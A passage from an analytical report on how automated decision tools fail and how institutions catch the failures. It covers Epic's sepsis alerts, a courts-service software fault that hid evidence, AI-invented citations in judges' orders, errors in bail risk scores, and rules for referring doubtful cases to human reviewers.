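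The study also measured how well the model ranked patients, regardless of the alert threshold, using the usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

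Perhaps the most damaging comparison was with the hospital's own staff, who gave antibiotics on time in all but 183 of the 843 cases that the alerts correctly identified. Staff would have had to check about 38 patients with alerts to find one whose treatment was late. At ten minutes a patient, that would take more than six hours.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive many false alarms tend to respond to fewer alerts or respond more slowly, even when an alert is correct, which is known as alert fatigue. The carers' benefit alerts in Britain mostly failed because nobody opened them, but a hospital alert can have no effect even when it appears on the right screen at the right moment.

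Alert fatigue is harder to measure than the false alarms that cause it. In Boussina and colleagues' hospital system, nurses passed about 55% of alerts on to physicians, and those patients were more likely to get timely antibiotics. The other 45% is not good evidence of fatigue, because the hospital had asked nurses to filter the alerts. A response rate that fell over several months would be better evidence, particularly if the alerts had not become less accurate.

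The effect of ignored alerts is easier to estimate. If staff at a hospital with Michigan's figures responded to 55% of alerts, and were no better than chance at picking the right ones, the alerts would lead to action in only 18% of sepsis cases, compared with 33% if staff responded to every alert.

A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describes interviews by Joshi and colleagues with leaders at 15 American medical centres. The leaders named alert tuning and clinicians' acceptance as major obstacles, and reported more distrust of machine-learning models than of simple rules. Some of that distrust may be reasonable, because the alerts are often wrong.

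### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first and had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients that linked the model to a 4% fall in deaths among sepsis patients (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*).

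Epic's argument about the threshold is weak. Michigan's threshold was within the range Epic recommended, and a higher one would have missed more than the 67% of cases that Michigan's missed. The AUC would have been 0.63 at any threshold. Epic had a better point about who should receive the alerts. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a New Jersey hospital system reduced mortality by 18% when it sent alerts from another Epic model directly to rapid response teams. That model predicts deterioration in general, so the result does not show that the sepsis model works, but it suggests that a dedicated team can make good use of alerts.

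Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from their different definitions of sepsis. Epic used billing records to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh, a co-author of the study, said that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

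A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), supports this explanation. It examined the model's scores for 77,000 adults. With scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. With only the scores from before staff had ordered tests or treatment, it did little better than chance. Much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis seems to have come from clinicians' own suspicions.

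Epic started work on a second version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan test appeared, and released it in 2022. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international definition based on organ damage and suspected infection (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Hospitals can train it on their own patients' records.

The new version is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems from 2023 to 2025. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same visits. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

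That still leaves roughly three to seven false alarms for every correct one. To get warning of sepsis that will start within the next 12 hours, hospital staff must handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduces the total but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. Dutta and colleagues likewise found that the second version gave some advance warning, but with so many false positives that its usefulness may depend on choosing the threshold carefully.

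The 60% figure is also somewhat high, because the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, when the new version's scores are unreliable if a patient has no blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the share caught there to about 42%.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the first, which had done badly in most outside tests by then. A 2026 meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, puts the first version's pooled AUC at 0.65, close to Michigan's original figure.

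### Switching the alerts off in spring 2020

Michigan Medicine had paused the alerts more than a year before the 2021 test appeared, for a different reason. After COVID-19 patients began arriving in March 2020, nurses reported getting more sepsis alerts than they could handle. The hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee, which oversees its AI tools, had the power to stop the alerts. The hospital paused them in April, between three and four weeks after the first COVID-19 admission.

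*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts the model produced at Michigan and three other health systems. The table gives the daily totals, aligned by the week of each system's first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
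| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had 35% fewer patients three weeks after the first case than three weeks before it. Over the same period, the number of alerts rose by 43%, though the increase was not noticeable until the second week after the first case. If Michigan followed the same pattern, the committee acted within about two weeks of the problem becoming visible. An automatic monitor of the share of patients with alerts might have detected the problem a week earlier, but it could hardly have done much better than the nurses.

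Accounts differ on whether the extra alerts were wrong. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call them spurious, because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues, who did not measure accuracy, are more cautious and point out that the patients who remained in hospital were sicker on average. Hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections, so even an accurate alert might have prompted the wrong treatment for COVID-19. The pause was sensible either way, because the nurses were overloaded and the model was not catching many cases they would have missed.

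Several things shortened the path from noticing the fault to acting on it. The fault inconvenienced the same people who noticed it, and they complained about the tool itself rather than about a single patient's case. Singh, who chaired the committee, was an expert on models of this kind. In the Australian and British benefit cases, by contrast, the people who understood the problem usually worked in different offices from those who could stop the process.

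The speed of detection also depends on the type of error. Staff notice false alarms because the alerts interrupt them all day, but a missed case of sepsis produces no alert. The model missed two-thirds of cases in 2018 and 2019, and measuring this took a research project.

The switch-off was not permanent. By November 2024, when Michigan moved to the second version, the first was triggering live alerts there again.

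The committee's current rules focus on approving tools. Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* requires a unanimous vote of the members present, with at least six of nine departments represented, but includes no procedure for an emergency shutdown. The committee meets monthly but can hold extra meetings. If a similar surge began just after a regular meeting, the wait for the next one would last about as long as the whole 2020 episode.

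### Watching for drift

The pandemic was an extreme case of drift, which is a change over time in a model's data or in the link between the data and outcomes. A hospital can spot a change in the data almost immediately by tracking patients' ages, the share of missing test results, or the number of alerts. But it can tell whether the link to outcomes has changed only after it learns which patients developed sepsis.

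Most drift is less obvious than a pandemic. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and suddenly became less accurate when the hospital changed its record software, because the new program stored the same measurements slightly differently. It also cites a change in American billing codes that almost immediately nearly tripled the recorded cases of severe sepsis. A model trained on billing records could become inaccurate after such a change even if the patients were the same.

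Drift can also build up over years. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and gave seven more false alarms among the other 89. A nurse would probably not notice one extra missed case, so a hospital needs to keep a count of missed cases.

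A hospital need not check many alerts to detect a large drop in the share that are correct. If that share fell from 12% to 6%, a reviewer who checked 200 alerts would expect to find 12 correct ones instead of 24, a difference that chance would rarely produce. In the 2021 study, about 22 stays a day triggered an alert, so a hospital of that size would collect 200 in nine days. It would then need more time to establish which patients had sepsis.

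Finlayson and colleagues recommend that a governance committee monitor the model's inputs, outputs and accuracy, and that IT staff warn the committee before changing any system that supplies the data. They also recommend that clinicians report predictions that clash with their own judgement, and be told what happened to their reports. This feedback is easy to neglect, as Allegheny County apparently did.

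### When treatment hides the answer

Alerts become harder to check against outcomes once staff start acting on the alerts. The hospital sees an outcome for every patient, but the staff's response to an alert may have changed it. This differs from one-sided feedback, in which an institution never sees the outcomes of some decisions.

Suppose that 100 patients trigger alerts and 12 of them are developing sepsis. Staff treat all 12 early, and six recover before their organs are damaged. The records then include only six sepsis cases, so the model looks half as accurate as it was. Alerts can also make the model look more accurate than it was. Under Sepsis-3, researchers infer a suspected infection from a culture and a course of antibiotics. If alerts prompt staff to order both for ten patients whose organs are failing for another reason, those ten will count as sepsis cases too. With the original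 12, the model will seem to have been right 22 times.

Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that the second effect may have inflated their results for Epic's new version. Recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, and the hospitals had only replaced one set of alerts with another, which is some evidence that the effect was small. They also repeated the test using only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, and the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The old version had failed the same kind of test by Kamran and colleagues.

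The cleanest solution is to run a model silently, producing scores that staff do not see. Michigan's charter requires six months of this before the committee decides whether a new model is ready for use. But a silent trial cannot detect drift that starts later, and hospitals are reluctant to hide the output of a tool they already rely on. Wong, Currey and colleagues wanted to test both versions silently but could not, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

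### How many hospitals check

Unlike Michigan, many hospitals have no data scientists of their own and no committee for AI tools. In a 2025 paper, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients (University of Minnesota). Hospitals were more likely to test if they developed their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to larger health systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

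Testing had become more common a year later. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal report on the 2023 and 2024 surveys, reports what share of the hospitals using predictive models had evaluated all or most of them.

| Hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2024 | After launch, 2024 |
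|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals using such models | 63% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a health system | 66% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| More than 400 beds | 65% | 74% | 61% | 65% |

The gap in accuracy testing between independent hospitals and those in a health system grew from 22 to 35 percentage points in one year. It is much wider than the gap between large and small hospitals, probably because a small hospital in a health system can share a central team of analysts.

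These figures may overstate how well hospitals evaluate their models. Only about half of hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and staff reported on their own institution. A hospital could answer yes whether it had tested a model once at launch or monitored it for years, and the question did not cover what it did with the results. Some 18% of respondents did not know whether their hospital checked its models after launch. When asked who was accountable for evaluating models, 66% named a dedicated committee, but the survey did not cover who could switch a model off.

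An independent hospital without analysts would be taking a risk if it relied on tests of Epic's second version done elsewhere. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold but had patients like Michigan's would miss many more cases than it expected. It would also get fewer false alarms, so its nurses would have less reason to complain.

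## Courts: missing case files and invented citations

For several years, case-management software in the courts of England and Wales hid some evidence from the people deciding cases, who would not have known to ask for it. American courts have had almost the opposite problem, with judges signing orders that cite invented cases. Unlike benefit offices, courts usually have an opposing party with a reason to read everything. This safeguard caught some of these errors but was little use against others.

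### Evidence missing from the file

In 2018, HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS), an agency of the Ministry of Justice, introduced software that organises the evidence judges, lawyers and caseworkers see but does not recommend decisions. The BBC's *Courts service 'covered up' IT bug that caused evidence to go missing*, published in August 2025, reports that a fault sometimes hid medical records, contact details and other evidence from the files used in court. The tribunal for benefit and child maintenance appeals seems to have been the worst affected. The BBC's sources said that bugs also affected family, divorce, employment, probate and civil money cases.

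According to the BBC's sources, a separate flaw removed more than 4,000 documents from hundreds of family cases, including some about child protection. HMCTS fixed the flaw but did not investigate whether it had changed the outcome of any case.

Senior technical staff had been warning managers about lost and corrupted data since 2019. In *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, the courts minister, Sarah Sackman (2025), told Parliament that HMCTS identified the main fault in 2023 and finished fixing it in January 2025. The Law Gazette reports that the technical problems occurred between 2020 and that fix.

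In March 2024, staff prepared a briefing on the fault for the chief executive. HMCTS had at first rated the risk to proceedings as "high" and thought it "very likely" that the fault had affected outcomes. But its investigators looked only at the benefit tribunal's most recent three months of cases. They identified 609 with possible problems, examined 109 further, and found one with a "potentially significant impact". HMCTS then decided that the risk was low and further checks were unnecessary. If the 109 were typical, the other 500 would have contained four or five more cases like that one.

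After an employee made a formal whistleblowing complaint, a senior IT professional from the Prison Service interviewed 15 witnesses. The resulting internal report, distributed in November 2024 and later leaked to the BBC, found that HMCTS had taken several years to react and still did not know whether the fault had affected outcomes, because it had never fully investigated. Alex Chalk, who was justice secretary during the first review, said nobody had told him about the problem.

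Managers did not tell judges or lawyers either, because they thought this would be "more likely to cause more harm than good". HMCTS told the Law Gazette that the people in each case had the documents anyway. In child protection cases, the local authority's lawyers usually prepare the bundle of documents the judge relies on. In benefit appeals, the department that made the original decision prepares the bundle, and the appellant can add to it. HMCTS said that if a document were left out, "it would be picked up in the hearing".

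This point is fair for child protection cases but weaker for benefit appeals, where the department preparing the bundle is the appellant's opponent. Benefits and Work's *Tribunals service covered up bug that destroyed social security appeal evidence* points out that most appellants have no lawyer to notice a gap. HMCTS also relied on judges and appellants to spot missing documents after deciding not to tell them that any might be missing. A judge who knew this could have asked each appellant at the start of the hearing to list what they had sent.

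If the chief executive first learned of the fault from the March 2024 briefing, detection took about four years, counting from 2020, and the response took another ten months. Ministers have since asked HMCTS to change how it decides whether to tell users about technical problems.

### From "no evidence" to one affected case

In September 2025 Sackman said there was no evidence that the fault had affected any outcome. A month later, *Social Security and Child Support Tribunal* (Sackman, 2025) reported that HMCTS had reviewed a sample of 455 potentially affected cases, and that in one of them a judge had confirmed that a missing document could have changed the result. HMCTS offered the parties a rehearing. It was also using new digital tools to check about 700,000 cases from the whole period of the fault.

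The Independent's *Hundreds of thousands of benefit cases to be checked for errors* applied the rate of one in 455 to all 700,000 cases and estimated that about 1,500 outcomes might be affected. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because HMCTS sampled only cases it already suspected.

The earlier investigation allows a rougher but more realistic estimate. If 609 suspect cases is typical of three months, there would have been about 12,000 over five years. At one in 455, about 27 of those would have had an affected outcome. But this estimate is very uncertain because the rate is based on a single case. Even if HMCTS chose the 455 at random, the sample is consistent with anything from one affected outcome to about 150.

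### The presumption that the computer was right

In a criminal trial, English law expects the defendant, the person least able to find a software fault, to raise it. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts presume a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defendant can show that it may not have been, the prosecution has to prove that it was.

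From 1984, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required anyone relying on a computer document to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997 because the section "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. It reasoned that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. Parliament repealed the section, and in 2000 a presumption that computers were working properly replaced it. The Commission's reasoning now looks too optimistic, since Allegheny County's tool showed wrong risk scores for more than two years.

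The best-known victims of the presumption are the sub-postmasters who ran local branches of the Post Office. Its accounting software, Horizon, reported shortfalls that did not exist, and courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters of offences such as theft and false accounting. Those who blamed the software needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the technical records. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a university research project, argues that sub-postmasters therefore could not rebut the presumption. Many recalled calling the Post Office's helpline and being told that nobody else was having trouble. The Post Office could have pooled their reports, but it was often the one prosecuting them.

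The government has argued that the Post Office convictions came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a different presumption would not have prevented. This is partly right, because a prosecutor willing to hide known bugs might also have certified that the software was sound. But a duty to prove the software reliable would at least have made the Post Office address the issue in every case, even when the defendant did not know to raise it.

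The ministry asked for views on reform between January and April 2025. It suggested that new rules should cover evidence generated by software, such as accounts and fraud alerts, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. In February 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill from Shami Chakrabarti and three other peers (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). JUSTICE, a law reform charity, says in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) that the amendment would require computer evidence to meet new conditions before a criminal court could admit it.

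Successive governments have resisted such changes because computers produce evidence in almost every kind of case, so a new test could cause delays. Beeban Kidron, who also sponsored the amendment, described this objection in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. The concern is serious because magistrates' courts in England and Wales have more than 370,000 open criminal cases. But the ministry's suggested boundary would address much of this concern because it excludes the most common kinds of digital evidence.

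### Two federal judges withdraw their orders

In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders that contained false material. On 30 June, one of them, Julien Neals in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion included invented quotations and gave the wrong outcomes for some of the cases it cited. A lawyer for the company listed the errors in a letter on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

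On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties to the case and relied on statements missing from the court's records. The state's lawyers questioned the order within days, and he replaced it. He removed the faulty version from the public docket and at first attributed the mistakes to clerical error.

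The judges explained themselves in October, after Chuck Grassley, the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them. Neals said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Wingate said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Staff in both chambers normally checked drafts, but these went onto the docket before the checks were complete. Neals has since put his ban on AI research into writing. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review each draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached.

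The courts corrected their errors much faster than the benefit agencies did. Neals's opinion stood for 23 days and Wingate's order for a few, because the lawyers could write directly to the judge who could withdraw it. The judges explained the errors only after about three months and a senator's intervention. Without those explanations, nobody outside the two chambers would have known whether the fault was in the software, the staff or the way drafts were released.

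On 31 July, the federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance on AI. It lets courts experiment with AI tools but warns judges and staff against delegating decisions to them. It tells users to verify all output, for which they remain accountable, and encourages each court to set its own policy. The advice is sound, but requiring people to check output does not ensure that they do. Both judges already had a checking process, and so did Deloitte when invented references got into its review of Australian benefit penalties.

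### Orders drafted by one side

A Georgia trial court cited invented cases in an order refusing to reopen Nimat Shahid's divorce. She had argued that the court was wrong to let her husband notify her of the case by publishing a notice. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) notes that the husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, as is common in many state courts. *Georgia Court Confronts Lawyer's Apparent Use of AI* (Freed, 2025) reports that two fictitious cases passed from the lawyer's earlier filing into the order.

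Shahid pointed out the fake cases when she appealed. The husband's lawyer responded with a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. One of those 11 supported a request that Shahid pay her husband's legal fees. On 30 June 2025 the appeal court cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer US$2,500 (Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*).

Above the Law, a legal news site, wrote that opposing lawyers and careful judges had until then caught fake cases before they did real damage. That protection fails if a busy judge signs one side's draft and the other side does not check the citations in time. In a case like Shahid's, the error then stands until someone pays for an appeal.

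It has happened in Georgia at least twice more. In May 2026 the state's Supreme Court cancelled an order denying a new trial to Hannah Payne, who had been convicted of murder. The trial court had relied on a prosecutor's brief that cited non-existent cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026). The Supreme Court suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and encouraged trial courts to review lawyers' submissions more carefully.

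On 10 June, the Georgia Court of Appeals found at least one invented case in another order drafted by a party's lawyer. EDRM's *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (2026) quotes the judges as calling it "regrettable" that the trial court had missed the errors. The trial court may well have signed the order before the Supreme Court's warning in May.

Software can check in seconds whether a cited case exists, so a trial court could run every proposed order through it before the judge signs. This check would have caught the invented cases in all three Georgia orders. But the June order also misquoted real cases and ignored binding Georgia precedents, and finding errors like these requires someone who knows the law to read the draft.

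All three orders came to light on appeal. A state could fairly cheaply find out how common the problem is by checking the citations in a random sample of orders.

### Are AI-assisted filings overloading the courts?

American courts alone had probably received hundreds of filings with invented citations by July 2025, according to the Volokh Conspiracy article. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, had recorded more than 500 by that November in his worldwide database of court decisions about such material. Both figures include only filings in which someone noticed an AI error. A competent brief written with AI looks like any other, so the figures do not measure how many filings people prepare with AI or how much work those filings cause.

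More filings overload a court only if it cannot keep up with them. HMCTS's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) describes several courts and tribunals that fell behind in 2025-26.

| Court or tribunal | New cases | Cases finished | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Up more than a third | Down 14% | About the same |
| Benefits and child support | Up 10% | Fewer than arrived | Up from 32 to 35 weeks |
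| Immigration and asylum | Up significantly | Up 40% | Up from 46 to 56 weeks |
| Family disputes between private parties | More than expected | Fewer than arrived | Down from over 40 to 35 weeks |

The queue grew in all four, so they are overloaded and not just receiving more cases. But the figures do not show that AI caused this. HMCTS attributes the extra immigration appeals mainly to faster asylum decisions by the Home Office, which are unrelated to how people write their appeals. AI is a more plausible cause in the employment tribunal. HMCTS says the tribunal finished fewer cases because they had become more complex, and AI could be contributing by helping claimants write longer claims and raise more legal points. To test this, HMCTS could compare the length of claims, and the staff time they take, in samples from before and after AI tools became common.

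The average time to finish a case is also slow to rise when a tribunal is overloaded, because it leaves out cases still waiting. Suppose a tribunal received and finished 100 cases last year, then received 133 this year and finished 86. Its queue has grown by 47 cases, more than six months' work at the new pace, but the average for the 86 finished cases may have barely changed.

HMCTS found in January 2026 that it might have overstated the number of open cases in the benefit tribunal by about 5,000. It also estimates that it missed about 6,000 completed cases in Cardiff over nine months because the case-management software did not exchange data properly with a new hearing-scheduling system.

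### Wrong inputs in bail and sentencing scores

Many American judges see a risk score at bail hearings, and some see one at sentencing. A single wrong entry in a defendant's record can change the score considerably. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail tool, has a published formula that assigns points based on the record and converts them to a score from 1 to 6. A defendant with one earlier conviction and no other factors that count gets one point for the risk of missing court, which converts to a score of 2. If a clerk wrongly records that the defendant missed a hearing last year, the defendant gets two more points and a score of 4.

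A defence lawyer who spots the mistake can recalculate that score by hand. Lawyers cannot do this with COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula is a trade secret. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form after a parole board turned him down in 2016. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler has described how he struggled to get it corrected, partly because he could not show how much the error had affected his score.

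Errors in the underlying records are common. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The researchers built simple models of how each magistrate decided cases, then looked for decisions that none of the good models could explain. These made up 2% to 33% of each magistrate's cases. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample, and every unexplained decision in it involved a data or form error, charges elsewhere that were missing from the county's data, or details that came up only at the hearing.

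The study examined magistrates, but a risk tool using the same data would have the same gaps. The results also suggest that courts cannot easily find wrong scores by looking at which ones magistrates override. Different magistrates made the same decision in similar cases only about 55% of the time, so a magistrate who overrides a score may just be stricter or more lenient than the others.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) states that the US has no systematic way to report or investigate errors in algorithmic sentencing, and that no organisation monitors the tools across states. This is one author's assessment, and a local court office may well correct a record with a wrong score when a lawyer calls. But the correction would help one defendant, and the office would have no obvious way to warn other courts that use the same tool. For medical devices, by contrast, the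 US regulator collects reports of harm in a national database.

Appeals rarely reveal whether a risk score was wrong. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if they received written warnings about the tool's limits and did not let the score determine the sentence. The second condition protects defendants, but it also makes a wrong score harder to challenge, because a judge who follows it will have given other reasons for the sentence. An appeal court can then uphold the sentence without deciding whether the score was right. Many defendants also plead guilty and give up most of their rights to appeal, and a bail decision may no longer matter by the time a higher court could review it.

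### What an opposing party can catch

The best argument that courts catch their errors is that someone with a stake in the result reads each document and can complain directly to a judge who can correct it. CorMedix's lawyers, for example, had good reason to examine the opinion because their client had just lost. In a benefit office, by contrast, a claimant often deals with staff who cannot change the software or the policy.

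The winning side has much less reason to point out a mistake, so the protection depends on the loser having a good lawyer and enough information. CorMedix had both. The sub-postmasters often had lawyers but could not see Horizon's technical records. In a benefit appeal, a missing doctor's letter may help the government's case, and an appellant who uploaded the letter will probably assume the judge has read it.

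An opponent's complaint usually corrects only one case, as with the tribunal rulings on Robodebt. Courts may also lack the records to spot a pattern. In April 2026, Sackman said that her ministry holds no central data on lost filings in the County Court, which hears most civil cases in England and Wales (*County Courts*, 2026). In another answer, published by Parallel Parliament, a minister acknowledged that some losses go unrecorded because nobody complains about them.

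## Software that refers doubtful cases to a person

In court, errors often come to light only after the decision, when the losing side complains. Some decision support tools instead decide only the cases they are likely to get right and refer the rest to a human reviewer. This can save staff a lot of time, but it protects people only if the tool refers most of the cases it would get wrong. If it wrongly decides a case itself, the decision goes out before anyone has looked at it.

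Computer scientists call this a reject option and have studied it since at least 1970. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two reasons for referring a case. The case may be ambiguous, because the available facts fit more than one answer, or it may be unlike anything in the data the tool learned from. Many common models measure only ambiguity, so they can give a high confidence score to a kind of case that was absent from that data. An office that uses one of these models needs a separate check for unfamiliar cases.

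### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when to refer a case comes from a 1970 paper by Chow. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains, the tool should refer a case when the expected cost of its own error exceeds the cost of a review:

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of a review

If a wrong decision costs £400, including the harm to the claimant, and a review costs £40, the tool should refer any case in which its chance of being wrong is above 10%. The confidence score doesn't have to be exact, as long as it is on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a review costs a fifth as much as an error, so the tool decides whenever its confidence is above 80%, whether it is 88% or 96%.

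Now suppose the office receives 10,000 cases a month and has enough staff to review 1,000.

| Tool's estimate of its chance of error | Cases | Errors if the tool decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | 60 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 150 |
| 15% | 700 | 105 |
| 40% | 300 | 120 |

With a threshold of 10%, the tool refers the 1,000 cases in the bottom two rows. If the estimates are right and the reviewers make no mistakes, the reviews prevent 225 of the 435 errors, and the other 210 remain. The reviews cost £40,000 and prevent £90,000 of harm.

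### When the threshold has to move

The threshold works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that cases with an estimated 5% chance of error are wrong about 5% of the time. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each type of outcome.

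If the cases marked 5% in the example are actually wrong 12% of the time, they produce 360 errors instead of 150. They meet Chow's test for referral, so the threshold on the tool's scale should drop from 10% to just below 5%. That would mean 4,000 reviews a month. If the office can do only 1,000 of them, it should keep reviewing the most doubtful cases, and 420 errors will go out. It has an argument for hiring more reviewers, since each additional £40 review would prevent an expected £48 of harm.

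Language models' confidence scores can be badly calibrated. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, had two small models answer each question 20 times and used the level of agreement as a confidence score. On medical exam questions, when all 20 answers agreed, one model was right only 79% of the time and the other 68%. The score was much more informative on mathematics questions, so an office can't assume that a score that works for one kind of case will work for another.

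A threshold can also become outdated. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial of a Google tool at two London screening services. The researchers had set the tool's threshold using scans from 2016. On scans from 2023, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other for further tests, more than twice the rate of the first human reader. The researchers reset the threshold after about two weeks, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

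The threshold should also depend on the length of the review queue. Saketos and colleagues add the cost of delay to Chow's rule, because each referral makes the cases behind it wait longer. Suppose illness halves the review team's capacity to 500 cases a month. If the tool keeps referring 1,000, the backlog grows by 500 a month, as happened on a larger scale with New Zealand's benefit reviews. If the delay caused by each new referral costs £30, the referral costs £70 in total, and the threshold rises from 10% to 17.5%. The tool then refers only the 300 most doubtful cases a month until the queue shrinks. During that time, 315 errors go out each month instead of 210, although the tool is as accurate as before.

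An office may reasonably prefer a delay to an error, especially when the decision would stop someone's income. It could keep paying that person until a reviewer is free.

Even with a full team, referring exactly 1,000 cases a month would be a mistake, because it would use all of the team's capacity. Planning for about 900 would be safer. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses the standard result from queueing theory that the average wait is proportional to u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. This ratio is 9 when the team is 90% busy and 99 when it is 99% busy. At 100% the queue has no stable length, because the team has no spare time to catch up after a bad week.

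### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats every review as equally useful, but reviewers are better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which the tool also learns where the reviewer is likely to be wrong. Their example is a model that is poor at detecting a type of melanoma that lacks pigment. Ordinarily it should refer these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

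In effect, this changes the rule to:

(tool's chance of error − reviewer's chance of error) × cost of an error > cost of a review

In the example, the tool would make 105 errors on the 700 cases marked 15%. If reviewers got 20% of them wrong, they would make 140 errors, and the office would pay £28,000 for reviews that made its decisions worse. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the reviewer is equally reliable on every case.

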